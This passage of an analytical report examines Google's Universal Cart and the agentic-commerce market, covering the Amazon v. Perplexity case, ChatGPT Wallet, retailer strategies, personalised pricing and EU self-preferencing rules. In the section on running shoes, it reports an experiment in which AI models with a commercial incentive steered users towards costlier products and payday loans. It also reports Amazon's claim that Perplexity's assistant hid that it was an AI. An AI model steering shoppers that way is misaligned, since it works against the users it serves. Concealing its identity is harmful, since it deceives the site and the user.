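Amazon sits on UCP's technical council, but to sell through Universal Cart it would also have to connect its shop to Google and accept Google's terms. Amazon blocked Meta's agent five months after both companies joined the council on the same day. Amazon may be more interested in UCP as a buyer, because the standard could let Buy for Me order from a Shopify shop without working through the shop's checkout pages.

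### The Perplexity case

Amazon has also gone to court to keep AI agents off its site. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. The dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking federal and Californian laws against computer hacking, and said the assistant hid that it was an AI agent.

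| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 March | A district court barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon |
| 17 March | The appeals court suspended that order |
| 4 August | The appeals court cancelled the order |
| 10 September | The appeals court refused to change its ruling |
| 21 September | Amazon filed an amended complaint |

The March order was a preliminary injunction, which applies only until the court decides the case. Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation. She told Perplexity to keep its agents out and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended her order eight days later while it considered Perplexity's appeal. This suspension, known as a stay, does not settle which side is right, although Webster's column called it a reversal.

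In August the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity. The federal law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then carries them out. Because Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly, the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon and that the assistant was a tool. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

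The judges also thought Amazon had shown little harm. Amazon was concerned that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges found this concern comparatively weak and abstract, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon's amended complaint, which Constantin describes, relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement is about whether those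 servers contact Amazon's, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on that point.

No court has reached a final decision. The August ruling concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win under the hacking laws, and Cooley notes that the judges left contract claims open. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon can still block them by technical means, as it did with Muse.

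Google may gain less from the ruling than Perplexity has. Cooley warns that an AI company could still be liable if its servers communicate directly with a shop's servers or if it exercises more control over the agent. An agent that runs on Google's servers and buys a suitcase while the shopper is asleep is closer to that description than an assistant in her browser. Google also has more to lose from a fight with retailers, because it needs them to buy its adverts and connect to UCP.

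### OpenAI since March 2026

After it withdrew Instant Checkout, OpenAI relied on merchants' apps inside ChatGPT and kept the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the standard it had developed with Stripe. A merchant that uses ACP gives its product information to the AI service and receives each payment through a token, a substitute for the card number that works only within set limits. Microsoft's Copilot Checkout, which opened in January 2026 with a small group of merchants, also uses ACP. Gap's chief technology officer said UCP gave merchants more control than ACP, although Gap was preparing to sell through Gemini at the time.

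OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa that lets an agent pay without access to the user's card number. Every purchase needs a security check. Users approve purchases with biometric verification, such as a fingerprint, and keep their card's rewards and protections, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

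For now, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use the wallet, through an OpenAI assistant called dots. In Germany, dots can research offers and fill shopping baskets, and its first partners include the price comparison site Check24 and the online grocer Knuspr, as iBusiness' *OpenAI nutzt vier deutsche Digitalplattformen für KI-Helfer dots* (2026) reports.

ChatGPT Wallet could solve Instant Checkout's shortage of shops, because OpenAI designed it for the payment systems that shops already have. A shop mainly has to give the agent access and keep its fraud checks from rejecting the payment. But if Amazon carries out its plan, OpenAI's agents will be unable to shop there, even though Amazon announced a $50bn investment in OpenAI in February. The wallet also won't raise the low conversion rate that Walmart saw, unless people are more willing to delegate a purchase than to press "Buy" in a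 chat.

OpenAI's advertising has grown faster than its commerce:

| Date in 2026 | Annualised revenue from ChatGPT adverts |
|---|---|
| March | $0.1bn |
| End of August | $1bn |
| Before the holiday season | $2bn |
| After Cyber Monday | $3bn |

The March figure comes from eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, the August figure from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the last two from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised figure is what a company would earn in a year at its recent pace. The $3bn rate follows the busiest shopping days of the year, so it may not last.

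OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5bn from adverts in 2026 and $53bn in 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). In August eMarketer thought the 2026 target had come closer, but OpenAI will probably miss it by a wide margin. Even if adverts had earned money at an annual rate of $1bn from their launch in February to the end of August, $2bn from September to November and $3bn in December, they would bring in about $1.3bn in 2026.

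The projection of $100bn for 2030 assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 per user. At its pace since Cyber Monday, OpenAI earns about $2.50 a year from each of its 1.2 billion weekly users.

ChatGPT's adverts explain little of Google's slowdown so far. At $1bn a year, they would have earned about $250m in the third quarter. Even if all of that had come from Google, it would account for less than half a percentage point of the five points of growth that Search lost. Some advertisers may also leave. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from the adverts.

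Google should worry more about the questions that people take to ChatGPT, because it cannot sell an advert beside a search that nobody makes.

### Walmart and Shopify

Walmart and Shopify both helped Google develop UCP, and both compete with it for the shopper.

| Company | What it gives Google | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products for Gemini and Universal Cart | Customer accounts, sales, delivery and returns |
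| Shopify | UCP connections to the shops it hosts | Merchants' fees, Shop Pay and the Shop app |

Walmart's experience with OpenAI's Instant Checkout led it to keep purchases in its own system. It had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026). Walmart put its replacement, Sparky, in Gemini as well as ChatGPT. Shoppers log in to their Walmart accounts, Sparky synchronises their carts, and they check out with Walmart.

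Webster thought this was little different from search advertising, because Walmart was using Gemini to bring people to its own shop. If so, it fits Google's existing business fairly well, as long as Walmart pays for the visits. Walmart also takes a risk, since Gemini may recommend a competitor with a better price. Walmart has reportedly discussed putting Sparky into Claude, Anthropic's assistant, so Google cannot expect it to favour Gemini.

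Shopify has even less reason to favour Google. It earns subscriptions from its merchants and fees on many of their sales, whichever assistant finds the customer. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that orders from AI shopping on Shopify have risen 15-fold. However, tests by the company QAwerk found that checkouts, product data and refunds were not ready for agents.

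Shop Pay holds the payment details of more than 100 million shoppers, so Webster seems to have been wrong when she argued in March that Shopify lacked stored cards "at scale". Her point that Shopify has no delivery network is stronger, but Google has none either. Google and Shopify complement each other as long as Google wants to show the products and Shopify wants to process the payments. They would conflict if Google started charging a commission, because the merchants who pay Shopify would have less left to spend.

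### Meta, TikTok Shop, Microsoft and Perplexity

Meta became a serious competitor within weeks. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026) reports that Muse passed ChatGPT to reach first place in Apple's app ranking ten days after its launch. By Black Friday, Muse was far ahead of Google in orders placed through AI agents on Forter's network.

Meta has a poor record in commerce, having closed live shopping on Facebook in 2022 and on Instagram in 2023. Muse overtook its competitors on Forter's network anyway, which counts against Webster's argument from Google's record. But agent orders are still a tiny part of retail, and the Amazon block shows how easily Muse can lose access to a shop that has no agreement with Meta.

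TikTok Shop sells to people who are watching videos rather than searching for products, so it competes with Google more for purchases than for searches. Digiday cites an estimate of $4.9bn for TikTok Shop's US sales. Even if that were one quarter's total, it would be less than half of the $11bn in quarterly purchases Google would need to replace one point of Search growth at a 5% commission. TikTok built its business around its own marketplace, which Google has chosen not to do.

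Microsoft and Perplexity matter less for now. Microsoft's Copilot Checkout depends on Stripe for merchants' product data and payments. In November 2025, Perplexity launched a similar service with PayPal that lets American users buy from participating PayPal merchants. Perplexity may affect Google more through its court case, which could decide how freely agents can visit shops that have not invited them.

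### The contest over the stored card

To pay, an agent usually needs a card that the shopper has already saved. Webster pointed out in May that on an iPhone, Apple's autofill can offer a card stored with Apple even inside Chrome.

Apple's feature affects Universal Cart mainly when Google sends the shopper to a retailer's website. In Google's native checkout, Google Pay supplies the card and there is no form for Apple to fill in. This gives Google another reason to persuade retailers to offer native checkout.

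Apple also depends on Google for AI. In January the two companies announced that Apple's next AI models would use Gemini technology. Google could therefore supply much of the AI behind Siri while Apple keeps control of payment and the customer relationship. As of April, Forrester saw no indication that Siri would be able to buy things through UCP.

It matters less to Visa and Mastercard which wallet wins, because they earn fees on card payments made through any of them. They want agents to keep using cards, and shops to be able to tell genuine agents from fraudulent ones. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both serve these aims, and the two networks have worked with the technology company FIS to help banks identify purchases by agents.

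Visa's and Mastercard's early tests of payments by AI agents were small. By December 2025 Visa had completed only hundreds of secure agent payments. In March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander announced what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent, but said it was not a commercial launch. Eight months later both networks were partners in ChatGPT Wallet.

Webster argued for leaving agents' payment details to card networks and banks. ChatGPT Wallet only partly does this, because the networks are involved but the wallet belongs to OpenAI, which sells adverts, as Google does.

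### Where Google is stronger

Google reaches more people who haven't yet chosen a shop than most of these competitors do. AI Mode and the Gemini app each have more than a billion monthly users, but ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are at least as impressive, because a weekly count leaves out many people who visit only once a month. Google's main advantage over OpenAI is ordinary Search, where it can show Universal Cart to people who don't want to use a chatbot.

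Google's product data is also unusually broad. The Shopping Graph has about 600 times as many listings as Shop Direct has products, although several shops may list the same product. Amazon probably knows more about which purchases people keep or return, but Google can compare the same product across many shops.

Google is furthest ahead in advertising. OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers in August, while Google has millions, whose existing campaigns can enter AI Mode automatically. A new advertising service has to persuade each shop that its clicks are worth buying. Google already has an auction and years of sales data with which to set a price. This advantage matters more for closing AI Mode's gap than a better checkout would, as long as people keep asking Google their questions.

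Retailers also have less to fear from Google than from Amazon. Ashish Gupta, who runs Google's merchant shopping business, repeated in May that Google was neither a retailer nor a marketplace. Target can give Google its prices and stock levels without helping a company that sells the same towels, whereas Amazon could use that information to undercut Target. Google is not entirely neutral, though, because it auctions the best placements.

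One commerce executive, whom Digiday did not name, said in May that Google had a better chance than OpenAI after Instant Checkout failed. That was before Muse and ChatGPT Wallet, which both rely less than Universal Cart on agreements with retailers. Google's good relations with retailers will matter less if agents can shop almost anywhere without such agreements, and more if other large shops follow Amazon in blocking uninvited agents.

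## Whether shoppers, merchants and regulators will accept Google as a shopping agent

A shopper wants an agent to find the best product for her money, but advertisers pay Google to show her theirs. In PYMNTS in May, Webster asked whether Gemini, given a request for the best running shoe under $150, would look for the best shoe at the best price or favour a merchant that had paid for a place in AI Mode. She expected it to favour the merchant because, in her view, Google had always put advertisers first.

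### Running shoes under $150

Suppose that three shoes meet the request. The figures are invented.

| Shoe | Price | How well it suits her | What the seller pays Google for a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $95 | Very well | Nothing |
| B | $120 | Well | $0.60 |
| C | $145 | Fairly well | $1.20 |

On an ordinary results page, C appears at the top, labelled as an advert, and A appears among the free results below. She might click on C, decide it costs too much and buy A. Google earns $1.20 and she still gets the right shoe.

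Google Search has shown adverts alongside free results for more than two decades, and people have kept using it. Labels tell them which results are adverts, the free results give them something to compare the adverts with, and Google would lose visitors if the adverts were usually bad. Google has promised to label adverts in AI Mode too.

This arrangement gets weaker as the list gets shorter. An agent that recommends only one shoe must choose between A, which earns Google nothing, and C, which costs the shopper $50 more and fits her less well. A label on C would be honest, but she would have no other shoe to compare it with. If the agent buys the shoes while she is asleep, she won't see the label before the purchase.

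Sellers would also pay more to be the only product recommended. If a page lists ten shoes and one shopper in 20 buys a particular pair, a seller that makes $25 on each pair earns an average of $1.25 per shopper who sees the page. If an agent recommends only that pair and half of the shoppers buy it, the seller earns an average of $12.50 per shopper, so it could pay Google ten times as much.

AI Mode has not gone that far. In July, when it showed products, it usually showed about four, but shoppers in Citation Labs' study often accepted such a list without looking further. Google could prevent payments from influencing what the agent chooses and sell adverts only beside that choice. But Highlighted Answers already puts sponsored links inside lists written by AI Mode.

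A shopper can check an agent's choice of shop more easily than its choice of product. Once she has settled on a shoe, she can compare several shops' prices in a minute, but she can't easily tell whether that shoe suits flat feet better than another. Google could therefore favour advertisers unnoticed for longer when recommending products than when choosing shops.

Lindsay Owens runs the Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank that campaigns against personalised pricing. In August she told a US Senate subcommittee that agents could be the most powerful tool yet for comparing prices, depending on whose interests they served (Owens, 2026, *Your Data, Their Profit*). She cited a University of Washington and Princeton experiment in which AI models with a commercial incentive consistently favoured the company over the user, steering people towards more expensive products and even payday loans. Google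 may not have given its models such an incentive, but the experiment makes Webster's worry harder to dismiss.

Owens also said that shoppers who use Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spend about 35% more than those who don't. This is weaker evidence because people who ask for help may already be planning a larger purchase.

Shoppers seem fairly relaxed about using agents. Nearly 70% of consumers in a PYMNTS survey were interested in using them for shopping tasks, particularly for finding and comparing products, where the conflict of interest matters most. They might feel differently if they caught an agent steering their choices.

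Owens wants the law to treat an AI agent like a broker or a lawyer, who must act in the client's best interest and disclose conflicts. Senator Mark Warner published a similar draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, in June. Disclosure would change little for Google, which already labels adverts. A duty to act in the shopper's interest would restrict it much more, because an agent could no longer choose C over A, however much C's seller paid.

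### What merchants gain and risk

Merchants that join Google's checkout gain a new way to reach buyers, apparently without paying a commission, and remain the merchant of record. The risk comes from the information Google sees before the sale.

If the shopper adds shoe A to Universal Cart but hasn't bought it after two days, the shop selling A knows little or nothing about this. Google knows her size, her budget and the other shoes she considered, and it can sell the next advert she sees to the shop selling C. Webster warned merchants about this in May. Google replies that merchants keep their customer data, which Webster called "technically true".

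Part of this problem existed before the cart. Google has always known what people search for, and a shoe brand's competitors can already advertise beside searches for its name. The cart also shows Google the price at which a shopper bought or decided not to buy. A shop can't avoid the problem by staying out of the cart, because Google still sees the searches and comparisons, and the shop loses sales. So each retailer may have good reason to join a system that retailers as a group would rather not have.

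Many large retailers have publicly backed UCP. Rijo lists Macy's, The Home Depot, the Indian marketplace Flipkart and the German fashion retailer Zalando among the companies that endorsed it at launch. But an endorsement requires almost nothing of a retailer and is weak evidence of how much that retailer will sell through Google.

The angriest complaints about shopping agents have come from small shops and concern Amazon. The Sling's *The Harm to Consumers and Sellers from Universal Commerce Protocol* quotes Hitchcock Paper, a Virginia stationery company that was included in Amazon's programme without its consent. The company said it then had to pay to get help, which it called "deceptive and wrong". Other sellers said Amazon's agent had tried to buy products they no longer sold. Google has mostly avoided enrolling merchants without their consent by asking them to apply.

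### Upselling and personalised prices

On 11 January, the day UCP launched, Owens began a series of posts on X accusing Google of building "an NSA for capitalism", according to PPC Land's *Google’s shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate*. She argued that Google would analyse people's chats and use them to overcharge them. She cited UCP's public roadmap, which promised "cross-sell and upsell modules" that would make suggestions based on "user context". Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the accusation.

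Google answered on X within two days. Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Mode Checkout Can’t Raise Prices* quotes its main points:

- Merchants may not show higher prices on Google than on their own sites.
- Upselling means showing people premium products that might interest them.
- Direct Offers can lower a price or add something like free shipping, but cannot raise a price.

This answers the claim about overcharging well, but it is a poor answer to Warren's broader complaint that Google would help retailers trick people into spending more. If Gemini learned that the shopper had $150 to spend and showed her shoe C first, it would break none of these rules. Nobody would have raised a price, but she would still spend $50 more than she needed to.

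Discounts can also lead to personalised prices. In her testimony, Owens imagined a parent who asks Gemini about a child's fever and then tells it to order a thermometer. She warned that the assistant could charge this parent more because the purchase was urgent. Under UCP the retailer sets the price, so Gemini could not add to it. But a shop could list the thermometer at $30 and use Direct Offers to give $6 off to shoppers who seem undecided. The worried parent, who doesn't seem undecided, would then pay $30, while a shopper who did would pay $24.

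Shops have long given discounts to hesitant customers, so not everyone will find this unfair. But in a poll by Groundwork and Data for Progress, 72% of respondents preferred smaller average discounts to giving up personal data for pricing. Groundwork campaigns on this subject, so its poll warrants some caution.

Some US states are restricting personalized pricing anyway. In July 2026 New Jersey banned retailers from using personal data to set individual prices for groceries and other household essentials, and by early August New York's legislature had passed what Owens called the strongest state ban yet. If such laws cover discounts, a retailer might have to give everyone the same $6 off, and would then have less reason to pay Google to work out which shoppers need the discount.

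### Does Google demand price parity?

The Sling, a site about competition policy, interpreted Google's promise about prices as a price parity rule, which prevents a merchant from selling a product for less elsewhere than on the platform. Such rules can raise prices because merchants can't charge shoppers less on platforms with lower fees.

Suppose Google charged a 5% commission and a shop wanted to keep an average of $100 per pair of shoes. Without a rule requiring equal prices, the shop could charge $100 on its own site and about $105 on Google. With such a rule, and half its sales in each place, it would need to charge about $102.60. People who bought directly from the shop would then pay part of Google's commission.

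The Sling's reading is broader than what Google said, though. Google compared prices on Google only with those on the merchant's own site, so a shop could apparently still charge less on Amazon. The rule also resembles Google's older policy of suspending merchants that change their prices at checkout, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Prohibit Showing Different Prices In Search/AI Mode vs Website* (2026) cites in defence of the rule. That policy protects shoppers from being charged $105 for a shoe listed at $95. But a shop could list the shoe on Google at $105 and charge that price there, and the listing would be accurate even if the shop sold the shoe for less on its own site.

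The legal precedent is unfavorable to Google. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against a similar rule in its advertising technology business. That rule stopped publishers from setting higher minimum prices for Google's ad exchange than for other exchanges. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the court has since ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but refused to break up the business.

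Her ruling relied on Google's monopoly power over publishers. Google has nothing like that power in retail, where it sells far less than Amazon, so a court might well accept the same rule there. But The Sling argues that Google could use its power in search advertising to gain power in shopping. For now the rule does little harm because there is apparently no commission for it to spread.

### Warren's questions about combined data

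Warren (2026) sent Pichai 12 questions on 3 February and asked for answers within two weeks. One was whether Google's contracts require merchants to charge the same price on their own sites as on Google. Most of the others concerned personal data. She asked whether Google would combine Gemini chats with retailers' records and with data from Search, Gmail and Maps, and whether health or financial information could affect what people saw. She also asked how Google would rank products from retailers that had not joined UCP.

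Her most specific evidence came from UCP's documentation on linking a shopper's account with a retailer. Shoppers apparently have to approve the link, but according to the documentation, the detailed choice of what to share "should be hidden in the consent screen". This may only mean that shoppers approve one request instead of a dozen technical permissions, which would be ordinary design. It could also mean that they can't share their loyalty number without sharing their past orders.

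Google's assurance that merchants keep their customer data doesn't answer Warren, because she was asking what Google would do with its own copy.

### The US search case

The main US case against Google concerns how people come to use its search engine. PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies* (2026) reports that Judge Amit Mehta found Google had kept illegal monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements worth more than $26bn a year. His final judgment of 5 December 2025 requires Google to give competitors access for six years to assets it had built up over two decades.

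Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to throw out the whole judgment, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government and the states think the remedies are too weak because Mehta let Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. In October the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

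If the government wins, fewer people could start their shopping on Google, for example on iPhones, but Google would also save the payments. If they still cost about $26bn a year, Google would be worse off only if it lost more than about a tenth of its $253bn in annual search revenue. The remedies already in force may matter more in the long run if competitors use what they receive to build better shopping agents.

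### The EU's rules against self-preferencing

EU law is more directly relevant to Universal Cart because it limits what Google can place on its own results page. In its 2017 Google Shopping decision, the European Commission told Google to treat rival price-comparison services and its own equally. Tech Policy Press' *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* explains that the EU later put a similar rule into the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for the largest online platforms. The DMA is easier to enforce because the Commission does not have to prove that a platform harmed anyone by favouring its own service.

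On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460m for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). PPC Land sets out the test it used. Google breaks the rule if:

1. it shows a service of its own in Search that is distinct from the search engine;
2. other companies offer similar services that also appear there; and
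3. it treats its own service more favourably.

A shopping feature counts as distinct if people who intend to buy can use it to compare offers on the page. It also counts as distinct if Google fills it from a pre-selected group of suppliers instead of searching the whole web.

The July decision does not cover Universal Cart, but the cart looks vulnerable to the same reasoning. People use it to compare and buy products, only retailers in Google's programme get its "Buy" buttons, and Google has put it on the Search homepage. Google could reply that no similar carts from other companies appear in Search, so it has none to treat unfairly. Inviting competitors to supply the cart would not easily solve the problem, because the Commission held that making companies become Google's partners to get equal prominence turns them into suppliers of Google's service.

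AI Mode is in a similar position. The July decision does not cover it, and the Commission said it would continue to discuss with Google how the same principles should apply to it.

Google changed its European search results on 8 September. Foo reports in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that a specialised search service, such as a hotel comparison site, now comes first, followed by two more with fewer details. Google's list of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants appears below them, without real-time prices. Google, which opposes the rules behind the change, called it the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history. Universal Cart, by contrast, would add current prices and a checkout to the page.

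### Why Universal Cart has no EU date

Constantin (2026), in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*, writes that the EU's absence from Google's plans is "not an oversight" and links it to the July fine, though this link is Constantin's inference, not Google's explanation.

Bethell, a legal director at Google, wrote in *An update on our compliance with the DMA* that the company had redesigned some features in Europe and completely removed others to comply with the Digital Markets Act. Google would be taking an obvious risk if it launched a prominent shopping service there while the European Commission was still checking its existing ones.

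Language is another possible reason, because Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, the next countries on Google's list, all use English. Ireland also uses English and is not on the list, but it is a small market and Google might prefer to launch across the EU at once. Google has also left the EU and Japan out of its rollout of adverts in AI Mode, and the DMA does not apply in Japan. The DMA is probably one reason for the missing date, but Google might have left Europe until later anyway.

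### Lost revenue or a slower rollout

An absence from Europe costs Google little at first, since the cart apparently earns no commission. The other constraints differ in how directly they affect revenue:

| Constraint | Effect on revenue | Effect on the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' distrust | Potentially large | People ignore the cart |
| A duty to act in the shopper's interest | Lower prices for adverts inside answers | Small |
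| Bans on personalised prices | Weaker demand for Direct Offers | Differs by state |
| Limits on price parity | Matters only if Google charges commission | Small |
| US search appeals | Uncertain, because Google could also save money | Small |
| EU self-preferencing rules | Fines, and changes to shopping adverts | Delay in the EU |

Most of these effects are still hypothetical. The EU's are the easiest to measure. The one-time fine of €460m (about $534m) was slightly less than what one percentage point of Search growth is worth in a quarter. The Commission can also impose daily penalties if Google fails to comply. PPC Land gives the limit as 5% of average daily turnover, or about €49m a day. At that rate, the penalties would exceed the original fine within ten days.

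Private claims can cost more than the fine. PPC Land reports that a Stockholm court ordered Google to pay £950m for harming a comparison shopping business. The claimant was part of Klarna, whose instalment loans Google plans to offer in its checkout.

The EU decision could also affect adverts that already make money. It covers Google's paid product listings as well as its free ones, and the Commission is assessing Google's proposed changes to its shopping adverts. If Google has to show those adverts less prominently, it will lose clicks in Europe whether or not Universal Cart launches there.

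Distrust could cost Google far more than any of this, but whether it arises is partly up to Google. Suppose that favouring advertisers raised AI Mode's revenue from 4 cents a search to 5. Google would still earn less overall if more than one in five of those searches went to a competitor. The actual threshold would be lower, because someone who stops trusting Google's advice about running shoes may also stop asking it about car insurance.
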